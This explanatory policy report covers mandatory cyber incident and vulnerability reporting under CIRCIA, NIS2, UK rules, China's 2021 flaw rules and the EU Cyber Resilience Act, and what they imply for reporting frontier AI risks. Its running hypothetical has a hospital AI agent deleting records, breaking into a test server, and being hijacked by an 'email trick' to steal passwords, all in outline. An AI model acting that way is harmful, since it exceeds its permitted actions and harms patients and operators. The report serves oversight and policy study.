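CISA counted more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents in force in 2024, in addition to the breach laws of all 50 states. The 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that CIRCIA would cover already report to the Pentagon. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that another rule for federal contractors, also with a 72-hour deadline, was close to completion in October 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) panel that autumn, which heard that an electricity or water company may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline.

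CIRCIA set up a council of agencies to reduce the overlap. The proposed rule would also let an organisation skip its report to CISA if it has already reported to another agency. For this exception to apply, a law or contract must require the other report, which must contain substantially similar information and arrive in time for CISA to receive it by the CIRCIA deadline. The two agencies must also have a system for passing the report on and a signed, published agreement.

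The hospital group would probably gain nothing from this, because its health privacy notice could arrive almost two months too late and its SEC filing would lack the technical details. Jaikaran doubts other regulators will give up their own requirements, since they collect reports for different reasons. But he thinks agreements could at least let a company report through one channel. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

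In November 2025 the European Commission proposed merging the EU's reporting channels into a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. An organisation would file there once, and the system would send the information to each authority entitled to it under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. The same proposal would require GDPR reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to people, and allow 96 hours to file them. In the example, the group would send all its Belgian reports through one website, while its American reports would stay the same. It would have until Friday morning to file the Belgian report about personal data.

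The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that national governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) says this position includes a new approach to reporting cyber and data incidents. The European Parliament must also agree, but the Swedish business federation's *Digital Omnibus* says divisions within the largest political group have interrupted the talks there.

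A shared website saves typing, but each law keeps its own test for when an attack must be reported. The hospital still has to decide whether the attack is "significant" under one law and "likely to result in a risk" under another, which may take lawyers longer than filling in the form. A common definition would help more but would be harder to agree on, because a privacy regulator has good reason to care about a small theft of psychiatric records that would not interest an agency looking for attacks on the power grid.

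### CIRCIA in late 2026

More than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, no company has to file a report under it. The statute sets the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, but they take effect only through CISA's final rule. CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, then missed both the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it and a later target of May 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026.

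The rule was still under White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the White House has often cleared such rules within a few weeks. The rule's text is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far CISA has met the many requests for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

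The Trump administration is also pressing for more voluntary reports. On 7 December it told regulators to immediately review their policies on incidents and reporting, and to encourage companies to share information with the government and each other (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rule would apply to 316,244 organisations. From 2023 to 2033, it expected these organisations to file 210,525 reports and the rule to cost $2.6 billion, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. CISA acknowledged that these figures were very uncertain.

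If all the reports came in the eight years from 2026, when CISA then expected the rule to take effect, the agency would receive about 26,000 a year, or 72 a day. The average organisation would file one report every twelve years and spend about $4,400 over the whole period. Most of the cost to industry would come from learning what the rule requires and from keeping records, and writing the reports would cost less than either, partly because so many organisations would have to study a rule under which most would rarely report. A reporting law for frontier AI developers would apply to far fewer companies, so the total cost of studying it would be much smaller.

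CISA's proposed threshold for schools shows how an agency can use evidence to decide who must report. CISA considered covering only school districts with at least 2,500 pupils. But the Department of Education analysed incidents that districts had reported voluntarily in 2023 and found that about 30% affected districts with between 1,000 and 2,500 pupils, more than in any other size group. CISA therefore proposed a threshold of 1,000, which covers about half of all local districts. The evidence was imperfect, since districts that report voluntarily may differ from those that don't, but regulators of AI have had much less of it.

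### Thirty reports and 89 incidents

There is little evidence on what such reports contain, and some of it comes from Britain, which kept its version of the NIS rules after leaving the EU. For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) tried to find out what operators had reported in 2024. The reports end up with GCHQ, an intelligence agency exempt from freedom of information law, so Ali and Hicks sent 22 freedom of information requests to the authorities that receive the reports first, such as the health department and the water inspectorate. Northern Ireland's finance department at first refused to give any figures, and other authorities withheld details on grounds of national security.

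The authorities had received 103 reports under the rules, 30 of them about cybersecurity. Over roughly the same period, the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps victims of attacks, classed 89 incidents as significant or highly significant. Ali and Hicks, whose study the Centre funded, infer that the rules may have missed around two-thirds of the significant incidents, and call the gap under-reporting.

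The two numbers measure different things, however. The 30 reports are from 2024, while the 89 incidents run from September 2023 to August 2024, so only eight months overlap. The centre also counts attacks on large organisations and government bodies that the NIS rules do not cover, and it can learn of attacks from sources other than compulsory reports. Organisations that the rules do cover must report an attack only if it affects the continuity of a service. If a spy copied a power company's plans without disrupting supply, the attack might well count as significant for the centre and still fall outside the rules.

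The 30 reports cover fewer than 30 separate attacks. Five describe one breach at a supplier to Scottish health boards. Another eight come from Northern Ireland, where the finance department said none resulted from a direct attack on the reporting organisation.

If 60 of the 89 incidents had struck retailers, universities and ministries outside the rules, the same gap could have appeared even if every operator had obeyed the law. It is also possible that operators hid many incidents they should have reported. To find the true rate, someone would have to list incidents that met the legal threshold and check how many the operators had reported. Ali and Hicks recognise most of these differences, including the centre's wider scope and other sources, but their data did not allow this check.

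The study's findings about the quality of the reports are more reliable. The health department in England received five reports of ransomware attacks that met its threshold, but held no information on how the attackers had got in, which is the detail other hospitals would most need. The authorities forward reports to GCHQ only once a year, which is too late to warn anyone. Under a bill the UK government introduced in November 2025, reports would go to GCHQ and the regulator at the same time. The bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, and would extend the reporting duty to events capable of causing harm.

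Deadlines seem hard to meet. Of 20 reports that the Scottish government received under the rules in 2024, 11 arrived more than 72 hours after the incident. Some of those 11 may still have met the legal deadline, which runs from when the operator became aware of the problem.

### Silence and ignorance

Britain's energy department received no reports in 2024. The figure alone doesn't show whether the sector had no significant incidents or whether operators hid them or failed to notice them.

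*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models the difficulty of enforcing a reporting duty when the authority cannot tell whether a firm knew about a breach. In the model, a firm may not detect a breach. If it does, it can conceal the breach, or report it and accept some reputational damage and legal risk. The authority audits some firms and fines those with an unreported breach, but the audit shows only that the breach took place.

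A simplified version shows why this matters. Let *D* be what a report costs the firm, *a* the chance that an audit will uncover an unreported breach, and *F* the fine. A firm that knows of its breach will report it if

*aF* > *D*

Suppose 100 firms suffer breaches, 60 of them notice, and a report costs $1 million. If the authority audits one firm in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 million for reporting to be less expensive than staying silent, so the authority sets it at $11 million. All 60 firms that know about their breaches then report. The authority audits about four of the other 40 and fines them a total of about $44 million for failing to report breaches they hadn't noticed.

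More audits do not solve the problem. If the authority audits half of all firms, a fine of $2.2 million is enough to make the 60 report, but the authority now catches 20 of the ignorant firms instead of four, and they again pay $44 million in total. Under any mix of audits and fines, a firm that has not noticed its breach faces an expected loss of more than *D*, because a smaller expected penalty would not persuade the others to report. The authority can reduce that loss only by lowering *D*, so a safe harbour also lets it threaten smaller fines.

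Fining only firms that knowingly hid a breach would reward firms for not looking, though it may seem fairer. Even if the authority could identify those firms, a firm that detected its breach would pay $1 million to report it, while a firm that never looked would pay nothing. Kolt and colleagues raised the same worry about AI safety tests. If the fine also applies to firms that didn't know about their breach, detecting it saves a firm a little ($100,000 in this example), on top of the damage that the firm can prevent by acting early.

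In the full model, firms can also change their security spending in response to the law. Laube and Böhme concluded that it may be difficult to set the fine so that compulsory reporting benefits society overall, even if the reports are very good at reducing losses. This result depends on the authority being unable to see what firms know, which can change. CIRCIA's requirement to preserve logs and messages for two years would help investigators work out when a hospital first learned of an attack. But the requirement begins only once an organisation has something to report, so a firm that never looked for attacks would have little to preserve.

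The problem is worse with AI developers, because a dangerous ability found in a test may leave no trace outside the company. An auditor could run the same test on the model, but the result would not show whether the developer had already run it. A separate rule requiring developers to run certain tests and keep the results would make it harder for them to claim they did not know about the danger.

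### Whether the reports are too many

The British figures partly support the Frontier Model Forum's warning that broad duties would bury serious reports under trivial ones. England's health department received 54 reports in 2024, of which only six met the legal threshold. But 54 reports a year is about one a week, which a small office can read. Some reports below the threshold may also be useful. The water inspectorate received five of these, all about cybersecurity.

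CISA would have more trouble, with an estimated 72 reports a day. It deliberately set the threshold fairly low to see patterns across many attacks. In 2024 it expected the programme to need 70 staff positions and $116 million for the 2025 financial year. If all 70 people only read reports, each would have about 375 a year, but the positions also cover management, rule-making and work with industry. In September 2026 the agency was still about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

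CISA's record with information it already had is more worrying. In 2022 GAO found that warnings from the government's sharing programmes came late, did not fit recipients' needs, and did not make clear what to do. CIRCIA specifically orders CISA to turn incident reports into useful warnings, which Jaikaran thinks may help, but only if the agency has enough resources.

Better forms can save analysts some work. In November 2026 CISA introduced a new incident report form that asks about the attackers' methods in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue. A computer can match two hospitals' reports if both choose the same entry from the catalogue, whereas an analyst has to notice the resemblance if one hospital writes that "someone tricked the help desk" and the other mentions "a suspicious phone call".

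Another complaint is that reports take up the time of the people fighting the attack. In the example, the hospital group has to send four reports by Thursday morning, when its technicians may not yet know how the attackers got in. Staged deadlines are meant to help. The 24-hour warning under NIS2 can be very short, and in it the organisation mainly states whether it suspects a crime and whether the incident could affect other countries. CISA's proposal lets a company send missing details later and allows a law firm or security company to file on its behalf. A large hospital group probably has such a firm on call. The proposal also covers small rural hospitals that Medicare classes as "critical access". A hospital like this may have only one technician who can answer the questions, and that person is also restoring the computers.

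It is still unknown whether the reports are worth this effort. CISA's proposal estimates the cost at about $245 million a year but does not quantify the benefits, such as earlier detection of large campaigns and safer software. Jaikaran cites a market forecast that put the cost of cybercrime to the United States at $452 billion in 2024. By that figure, the rule would cover its cost if it reduced losses by about one part in 1,800. However, the forecast covers every kind of cybercrime, including much that would never lead to a CIRCIA report, and there is no American evidence yet on whether the reports would prevent any of it. Congress has told GAO to report on the effects on businesses a year after the final rule.

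## Compulsory reports of software weaknesses, 2021 to 2026

CIRCIA, NIS2 and the GDPR require reports of incidents. China (since 2021) and the European Union (since September 2026) also require companies to report weaknesses in the products they sell. Companies can have to report even if they have not been attacked themselves, and in China even if nobody has. These are the closest cybersecurity laws to a duty to report emerging AI risks, because an AI developer can often discover what its model can do before anyone gets hurt.

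### China's two-day rule

In July 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other Chinese authorities issued rules on security flaws in "network products", which include hardware and software. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by Duan and Xie, sets out the duties the rules give to different groups. A company that supplies a network product must report a flaw in it to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The report gives the product's name and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

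The company must also repair the flaw and help its customers install the repair. If it refuses to comply, or if its failure has severe consequences, it faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000. The rules encourage other people to report flaws to the ministry but do not require it.

The rules bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the product's maker has dealt with it, unless the maker agrees to a joint assessment and the authorities then release the information. Researchers may not exaggerate a flaw's danger or release tools for exploiting it, and they need the police ministry's approval to publish flaws during "major national events". They may not share details of an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

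These rules partly resemble coordinated disclosure, but Chinese researchers can no longer, in most cases, threaten to publish a flaw if the vendor does nothing. Once a researcher tells the vendor, the ministry must also be told within two days, so the state learns of the flaw whether or not the vendor fixes it. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes the result as near-total collection of the software flaws discovered in China.

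### Alibaba and Log4j

The rules were less than three months old when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found one of the most serious flaws in years. It was in Log4j, a free component that keeps a record of what a program does, which developers had built into thousands of software packages. An attacker who could get a specially written line of text into that record could make the computer run the attacker's code.

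The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reconstructed what happened next. The engineer reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Apache's volunteers had written a fix by 5 December, but on 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat. Apache rushed out the fix the next day. Alibaba told the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache.

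The ministry had already heard about the flaw from someone else on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. It suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from its partnership for sharing threat information. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time.

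It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rules. Log4j was Apache's software, and Shen, in *Apache Log4j bug*, notes that the rules only "encourage" companies to report flaws in other people's products. Shen wrote for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, but Duan and Xie summarize the rules the same way. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty more broadly, as covering products a company uses. Whatever the text requires, other Chinese companies could see that it was risky to tell a foreign software maker first. The Review Board worried that this would deter researchers from following the normal practice. It asked the Chinese government about any penalty and got no answer on that point.

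If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days, officials would have known about the flaw two weeks before the public upgrade. They could have used the time to protect Chinese networks or to break into foreign ones. CyberScoop reported that the Board found no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before it became public.

### Where the Chinese reports go

The industry ministry must pass the reports to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency team, which runs a database of its own. The emergency team shares that database with partner organisations, which are supposed to use it in the security services they sell. Cary and Del Rosso found three surprising names among the partners:

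- the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service
- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with a connection to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence

So organisations with an interest in hacking can read the reports. It is harder to establish whether they have used any in an attack. Cary and Del Rosso cite Microsoft, which reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more *zero-days* (flaws that the product's maker does not yet know about) and that the new rules were a likely cause. They concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The hackers may also have become better at finding flaws themselves.

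There is some evidence that manufacturers are not getting the reports. From 2018 to 2020, the emergency team published a few hundred flaws a year in its database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations. In 2022 it published only ten. Slow repairs could explain part of the fall, since the rules forbid publishing a flaw before it is repaired. But Cary and Del Rosso argue that if the ministry were warning manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared in the database once repairs came out. One foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry said that it received no reports about its products in return and that it was hearing much less from researchers in China than before.

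The system may still help Chinese defenders. A security company with early access to reports of flaws can block attacks on its customers before a fix exists, although Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that companies have this access. Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States against copying the system. The US government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks, and in 2018 and 2019 the typical flaw had a fix about nine days after it was reported, which leaves officials little time to act.

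### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU chose a higher threshold. Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act, which took effect on 11 September 2026, applies to makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. It also applies to organisations that support open-source software, to the extent that they take part in developing it, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.)

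Manufacturers must report a vulnerability only if attackers are actively exploiting it. The definition in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission, so a break-in by a tester hired by the owner does not count. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an intruder hiding malicious code in an update.

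Suppose thieves start using the email trick from the hospital example to steal passwords, and the agent's developer finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* would work like this:

1. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the developer sends an early warning.
2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it sends a fuller notification, with general information about the flaw and the attack.
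3. Within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, it sends a final report. (For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.)

The deadline for the final report depends on the repair, so if the developer cannot find one, the deadline never arrives.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the attacks, even if it learns from a customer's complaint or a news story. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that, under guidance issued in July 2026, the duty to report covers products that the maker no longer supports. But makers do not have to search their old products for flaws, so a company may avoid having to report some of them by not looking.

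The developer files once, on a platform run by ENISA. The report goes to the national response team in the country where the developer has its main EU base and, normally, to ENISA at the same time. The national team then forwards it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is sold.

The national team can delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances, on "justified cybersecurity-related grounds". Article 16 of the Act gives the example of a flaw still going through coordinated disclosure. The maker can ask for a delay. Any delay may last only as long as strictly necessary, and the team must explain its decision to ENISA. In rarer cases, ENISA at first receives only general information, if the maker indicates that attackers have used the flaw in just one member state, or that spreading the details would harm that state's essential interests or create an imminent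 high risk. In December 2025 the Commission adopted more detailed conditions for delays.

ENISA's Single Reporting Platform was still not running on 29 June 2026, less than three months before companies had to use it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live*. Markovic (2026) reported on 14 September that it was live, in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

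### The danger of a shared store

In October 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, a group of security experts asked EU lawmakers to reconsider requiring these reports, in an open letter reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a real-time database of unrepaired flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn*. The digital rights group EFF, which signed the letter, argued that criminals are more likely to learn of a flaw if more people know about it, and that governments might add the flaws to their own stock of weapons.

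A little arithmetic shows how the risk of a leak grows. Let *p* be the chance that any one office leaks a report before a repair exists, and *n* the number of offices that hold it. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A report on a weakness in a product sold throughout the EU could reach 27 national teams and ENISA, or 28 offices. If each office has a 1% chance of leaking it, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a leak is about 25%. If the first national team delays forwarding the report, only that team and ENISA hold it, and the chance falls to about 2%. Leaks are not really independent, as these figures assume, because all the offices use the same platform. An intruder there might get many reports at once, including some that a national team had held back. Similar leaks have happened on a smaller scale, as when a hacker intercepted CERT's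 documents in 2003.

The threshold is probably the more important safeguard. Article 14 covers only flaws that at least one attacker is already using. A leak could inform more attackers, but that is less harmful than revealing a flaw none of them knew about. Secrecy also leaves users unable to protect themselves from attacks already under way. China's ministry collects flaws that attackers may not yet know about, and a leak of those could do much more damage. The general wording of the EU's 72-hour notification also helps, because an intruder would learn roughly where a flaw lies but might still have to work out how to use it.

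These safeguards protect less against governments deliberately using the reported flaws. Delaying when a report is forwarded keeps it from other countries, but the first national team still has it, and that team's government may also run an intelligence service. A flaw that criminals are already using is less useful to an intelligence service than a new one, because the maker is working on a repair, but it could still be useful for a few days.

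Companies have also objected. *Balancing risk*, by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology firms, criticises both the EU's plan and a 2023 American bill for letting more people know about unpatched flaws. The alliance's members have a stake in this because they would have to file the reports, but independent researchers made the same argument.

### A software flaw and a dangerous ability

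Here is how the two laws would treat the hospital agent, assuming it counts as a product under both and setting aside China's separate rules on AI.

| What has happened | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| In a test, the agent finds a new flaw in another company's server software | The server's maker must report within two days of learning of it | No duty |
| A researcher tells the developer about the email trick | The developer must report within two days | No duty |
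| Thieves use the email trick | The same two-day duty, from when the developer first learned of the trick | The developer must send a warning within 24 hours |
| Testers conclude that the agent can find new flaws by itself | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |

The capability finding in the last row falls outside both laws because nothing in the agent is broken. Some customers may even want the agent because it can find flaws.

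A law that did cover such findings could not just copy the rules for software. The server's maker can repair its flaw, and once users have installed the repair, the old report is mostly harmless. But the agent will still be able to find other flaws. Its developer can restrict who uses it, block certain requests or postpone its release, but none of these removes that ability, so a rule that keeps findings secret until there is a fix could keep them secret indefinitely. It might be better to publish once the operators of likely targets have had time to strengthen them.

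Other companies' models may have the same ability without their developers knowing. Log4j posed a similar problem, since nobody had a full list of the programs that contained it. But an organisation that found Log4j in its systems could install Apache's upgrade. A rival AI developer would have to run its own tests, and a filter that works on one model may fail on another. The rival therefore needs the warning as much as the government does, but neither law was designed to warn rivals. A ban on telling foreigners, like the one in China's rules, would be especially harmful if the rival were abroad.

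Unlike a report of a software flaw, a warning about an AI capability can often leave out the details an attacker would need. A server's maker needs enough detail to reproduce a flaw, and an attacker could use the same detail. Hospitals could prepare for a new kind of attack if they knew only that an AI agent can break into a certain type of server unaided, so the developer could withhold the instructions and tools that produced the result. Even this limited warning tells attackers which model to try, though, and if anyone can download the model, nobody can withdraw it.

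Governments would also have more time to act on reports of AI capabilities than on reports of software flaws. Cary and Del Rosso argue against collecting software flaws partly because repairs appear quickly. Other developers may take months to match an AI capability, which would give an agency time to warn hospitals and check that they have responded. The delay would also give an intelligence service time to consider exploiting the capability.

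The threshold would be harder to write for AI. Whether attackers have used a software flaw is a yes-or-no question, even if the evidence is sometimes unclear. An agent's success rate can vary. It might break into the practice server in three attempts out of 100, then in 40 out of 100 once testers give it better tools. Applied to AI, the EU's test would require a report only after someone had used the ability in an attack, while China's could require one after the first success in testing. An AI law would need a threshold between these, such as a set success rate on a specified test, and someone would have to update the test as models improved.

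## AI incident databases and voluntary promises, 2018 to 2025

AI had nothing like CERT in late 2018, when Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that the aviation and nuclear power industries recorded their failures systematically, while AI companies repeated one another's mistakes because nobody kept a shared record. The database opened to the public in 2020 with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies.

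### Cases that reach the news

Anyone can send the database a link to a public account of harm involving an AI system. Editors decide whether the case qualifies, group accounts of the same event under one entry, and add labels such as the companies involved and the kind of harm. For example, a local newspaper's story about an AI agent deleting a hospital's records could become an entry.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a similar monitor in November 2023. It relies mainly on software that scans news articles from around the world, picks out those that seem to describe harm from AI, and groups them by event. The software can cover far more news than a few editors could read, but it can only find incidents that journalists have reported.

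The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, and the OECD's collection has a "hazards" category for events that could plausibly lead to harm. But the technician who stopped the hospital agent in time had little reason to call a newspaper, and the testers who watched it break into a practice server probably had contracts that forbade them from doing so. Developers publish some capability findings when they release a model, but they choose which ones.

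News stories also tend to leave out the cause. Researchers sorted the database's early cases into three types of failure, which Avin and colleagues list as specification, robustness and assurance. Roughly, these mean that the designers asked for the wrong thing, the system could not handle unfamiliar conditions, or nobody could monitor and control it properly. The lost hospital records could belong to any of the three, and a story about postponed operations would not show which, though the developer's logs might.

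McGregor says that after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed cases of their own as he had hoped. He attributes companies' reluctance to the fear that an honest record of harm will become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending, and McGregor expects courts to extend the same reasoning to AI. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

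He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make the hospital agent safer, but other developers would learn nothing from it. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because officials already know how to handle software flaws and powerful companies have less reason to object. A government that followed this advice would hear about thieves using the email trick long before it asked about deleted records, because no attacker deleted them.

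### Early calls for developers to share

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how AI developers could give outsiders evidence that they were behaving responsibly. The 59 authors, many of them at OpenAI or Google, pointed out that passengers trust aeroplanes because of the laws and institutions behind them, not the manufacturers' advertising. One of their ten recommendations was that developers share more information about AI incidents, partly through joint channels, so that people would better understand how AI systems can misbehave.

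That recommendation was a request to developers. A year later Avin and colleagues, who included several of the same people, suggested that sharing incidents could become a legal requirement. Until then, they wanted developers to be able to report anonymously to a trusted third party, which would run a secure website and openly explain how it removed identifying details. That same year, the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act already included incident sharing.

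Anonymity would reduce the damage to a company's reputation, but it is hard to achieve when only a few companies build frontier models. People in the industry might recognise the maker of an agent that maintains hospital networks. If the third party removed enough detail to prevent this, a rival might be unable to tell whether its own agent had the same problem.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

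On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to set up or join a forum and to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

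The voluntary promises covered findings about what models could do, but they set no deadline for sharing those findings and no penalty for failing to share them. Many of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum they had promised, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members did not sign an agreement to share information until March 2025, 20 months later.

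### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden made part of this compulsory. His executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of *red-team* tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The order specifically mentioned helping with biological weapons, finding software flaws and self-copying.

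This was the first US requirement to report information about AI risks even when no incident had occurred. If the model behind the hospital agent was large enough, its developer would have had to report the break-in on the practice network.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from companies about industry's ability to support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the risk of prison would presumably deter its managers. Critics argued that Congress never intended the Act for routine oversight of a commercial technology.

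The order set its threshold by computing power, at least until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would just cross the line. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had used about a fifth of that. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

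A developer can work out *C* before training begins, so it knows early whether it will have to report, but it can't know in advance how often a finished agent will break into a server. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If a second company built an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, it might owe no report at all. The order also required companies to hand over test results without requiring them to run the tests. This left companies with an incentive not to look for risks, a problem that worried Kolt and colleagues.

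The Commerce Department began with a survey of developers in early 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. CISA's proposed rule for cyber incidents would cover more than 20,000 times as many organisations.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the permanent rule was finished. The companies' reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything important from them. A reporting duty that depends on an executive order is fragile because the next president can revoke it.

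Federal efforts after that were voluntary. A week before the revocation, CISA (2025) had published a playbook on how companies could voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with it. In June 2026, Trump signed an order seeking government access to new models for a 30-day review, but only with the developers' permission, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

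### What the Forum's members agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of 28 March 2025 covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum sets out in its 2026 brief:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a way to bypass its safeguards.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it, including details of who might attack and how.
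- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The email trick belongs in the first group and the break-in on the practice server in the third. The deleted records are harder to place. Their deletion might reveal a flaw in the agent's intended function, but the agreement has no category for accidents as such, and the Forum says it focuses on the most serious risks of frontier AI.

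Members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that learns a rival's agent can break into a certain type of server may use the warning to test its own agent or improve its filters, but not to build a better hacking product. Outsiders have no obvious way to check that members keep to these limits, since a method for testing whether a model can break into servers may also help a company train one to do it. The Forum also designed the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

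The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum says it enables members to share information, so a member that shares nothing may not be breaking it. The Forum also told a government workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

Meserole, who heads the Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that he had joined it because information about frontier AI would need trusted channels from industry to the public and policymakers. His testimony also mentions the private exchange. The Forum publishes general research on its website, but the exchange has so far carried information only between developers.

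### Company practice in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, examined developers' voluntary practices in its 2025 AI Safety Index. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five Western companies it assessed, and called the details of how they used the Forum's agreement "unclear". The companies differed more in what they promised governments and what they published about misuse of their models.

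| Company | Promise to tell a government about a dangerous model | Public reports of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify the US government if a model needs more than its second level of protection | Two listed, both from 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims" to share information if a model poses a serious risk to the public that it has not dealt with | One listed, from January 2025 |
| OpenAI | None found | Eight, from February 2024 to October 2025 |
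| Meta | None found | Quarterly reports on its platforms, but none on frontier models |
| xAI | None found | None listed |

The misuse reports describe criminals, propagandists and government hackers whom the companies caught. These reports are useful to other defenders, but they are also the kind a company is most willing to publish, because someone else is to blame. A report that the company's own agent had deleted hospital records would make the company look much worse.

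A company marked "No information found" may still be taking action internally. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans for AI safety incidents and had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o after an update made it too flattering. Such plans help a company contain an incident, but they don't commit it to telling anyone else about it.

The three Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, already had a legal duty to report. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to remove illegal content, retrain or adjust the model if necessary, and report the content to the authorities. The institute notes that these rules are about controlling information and not about catastrophic risks, so they would probably not have covered the practice server. Z.ai also said it had set up emergency contacts with government agencies, reachable within 24 hours.

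### Plans for an AI sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a wider exchange, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), that would also serve critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies could use it to warn one another and the government, which could then alert hospitals to a new kind of attack.

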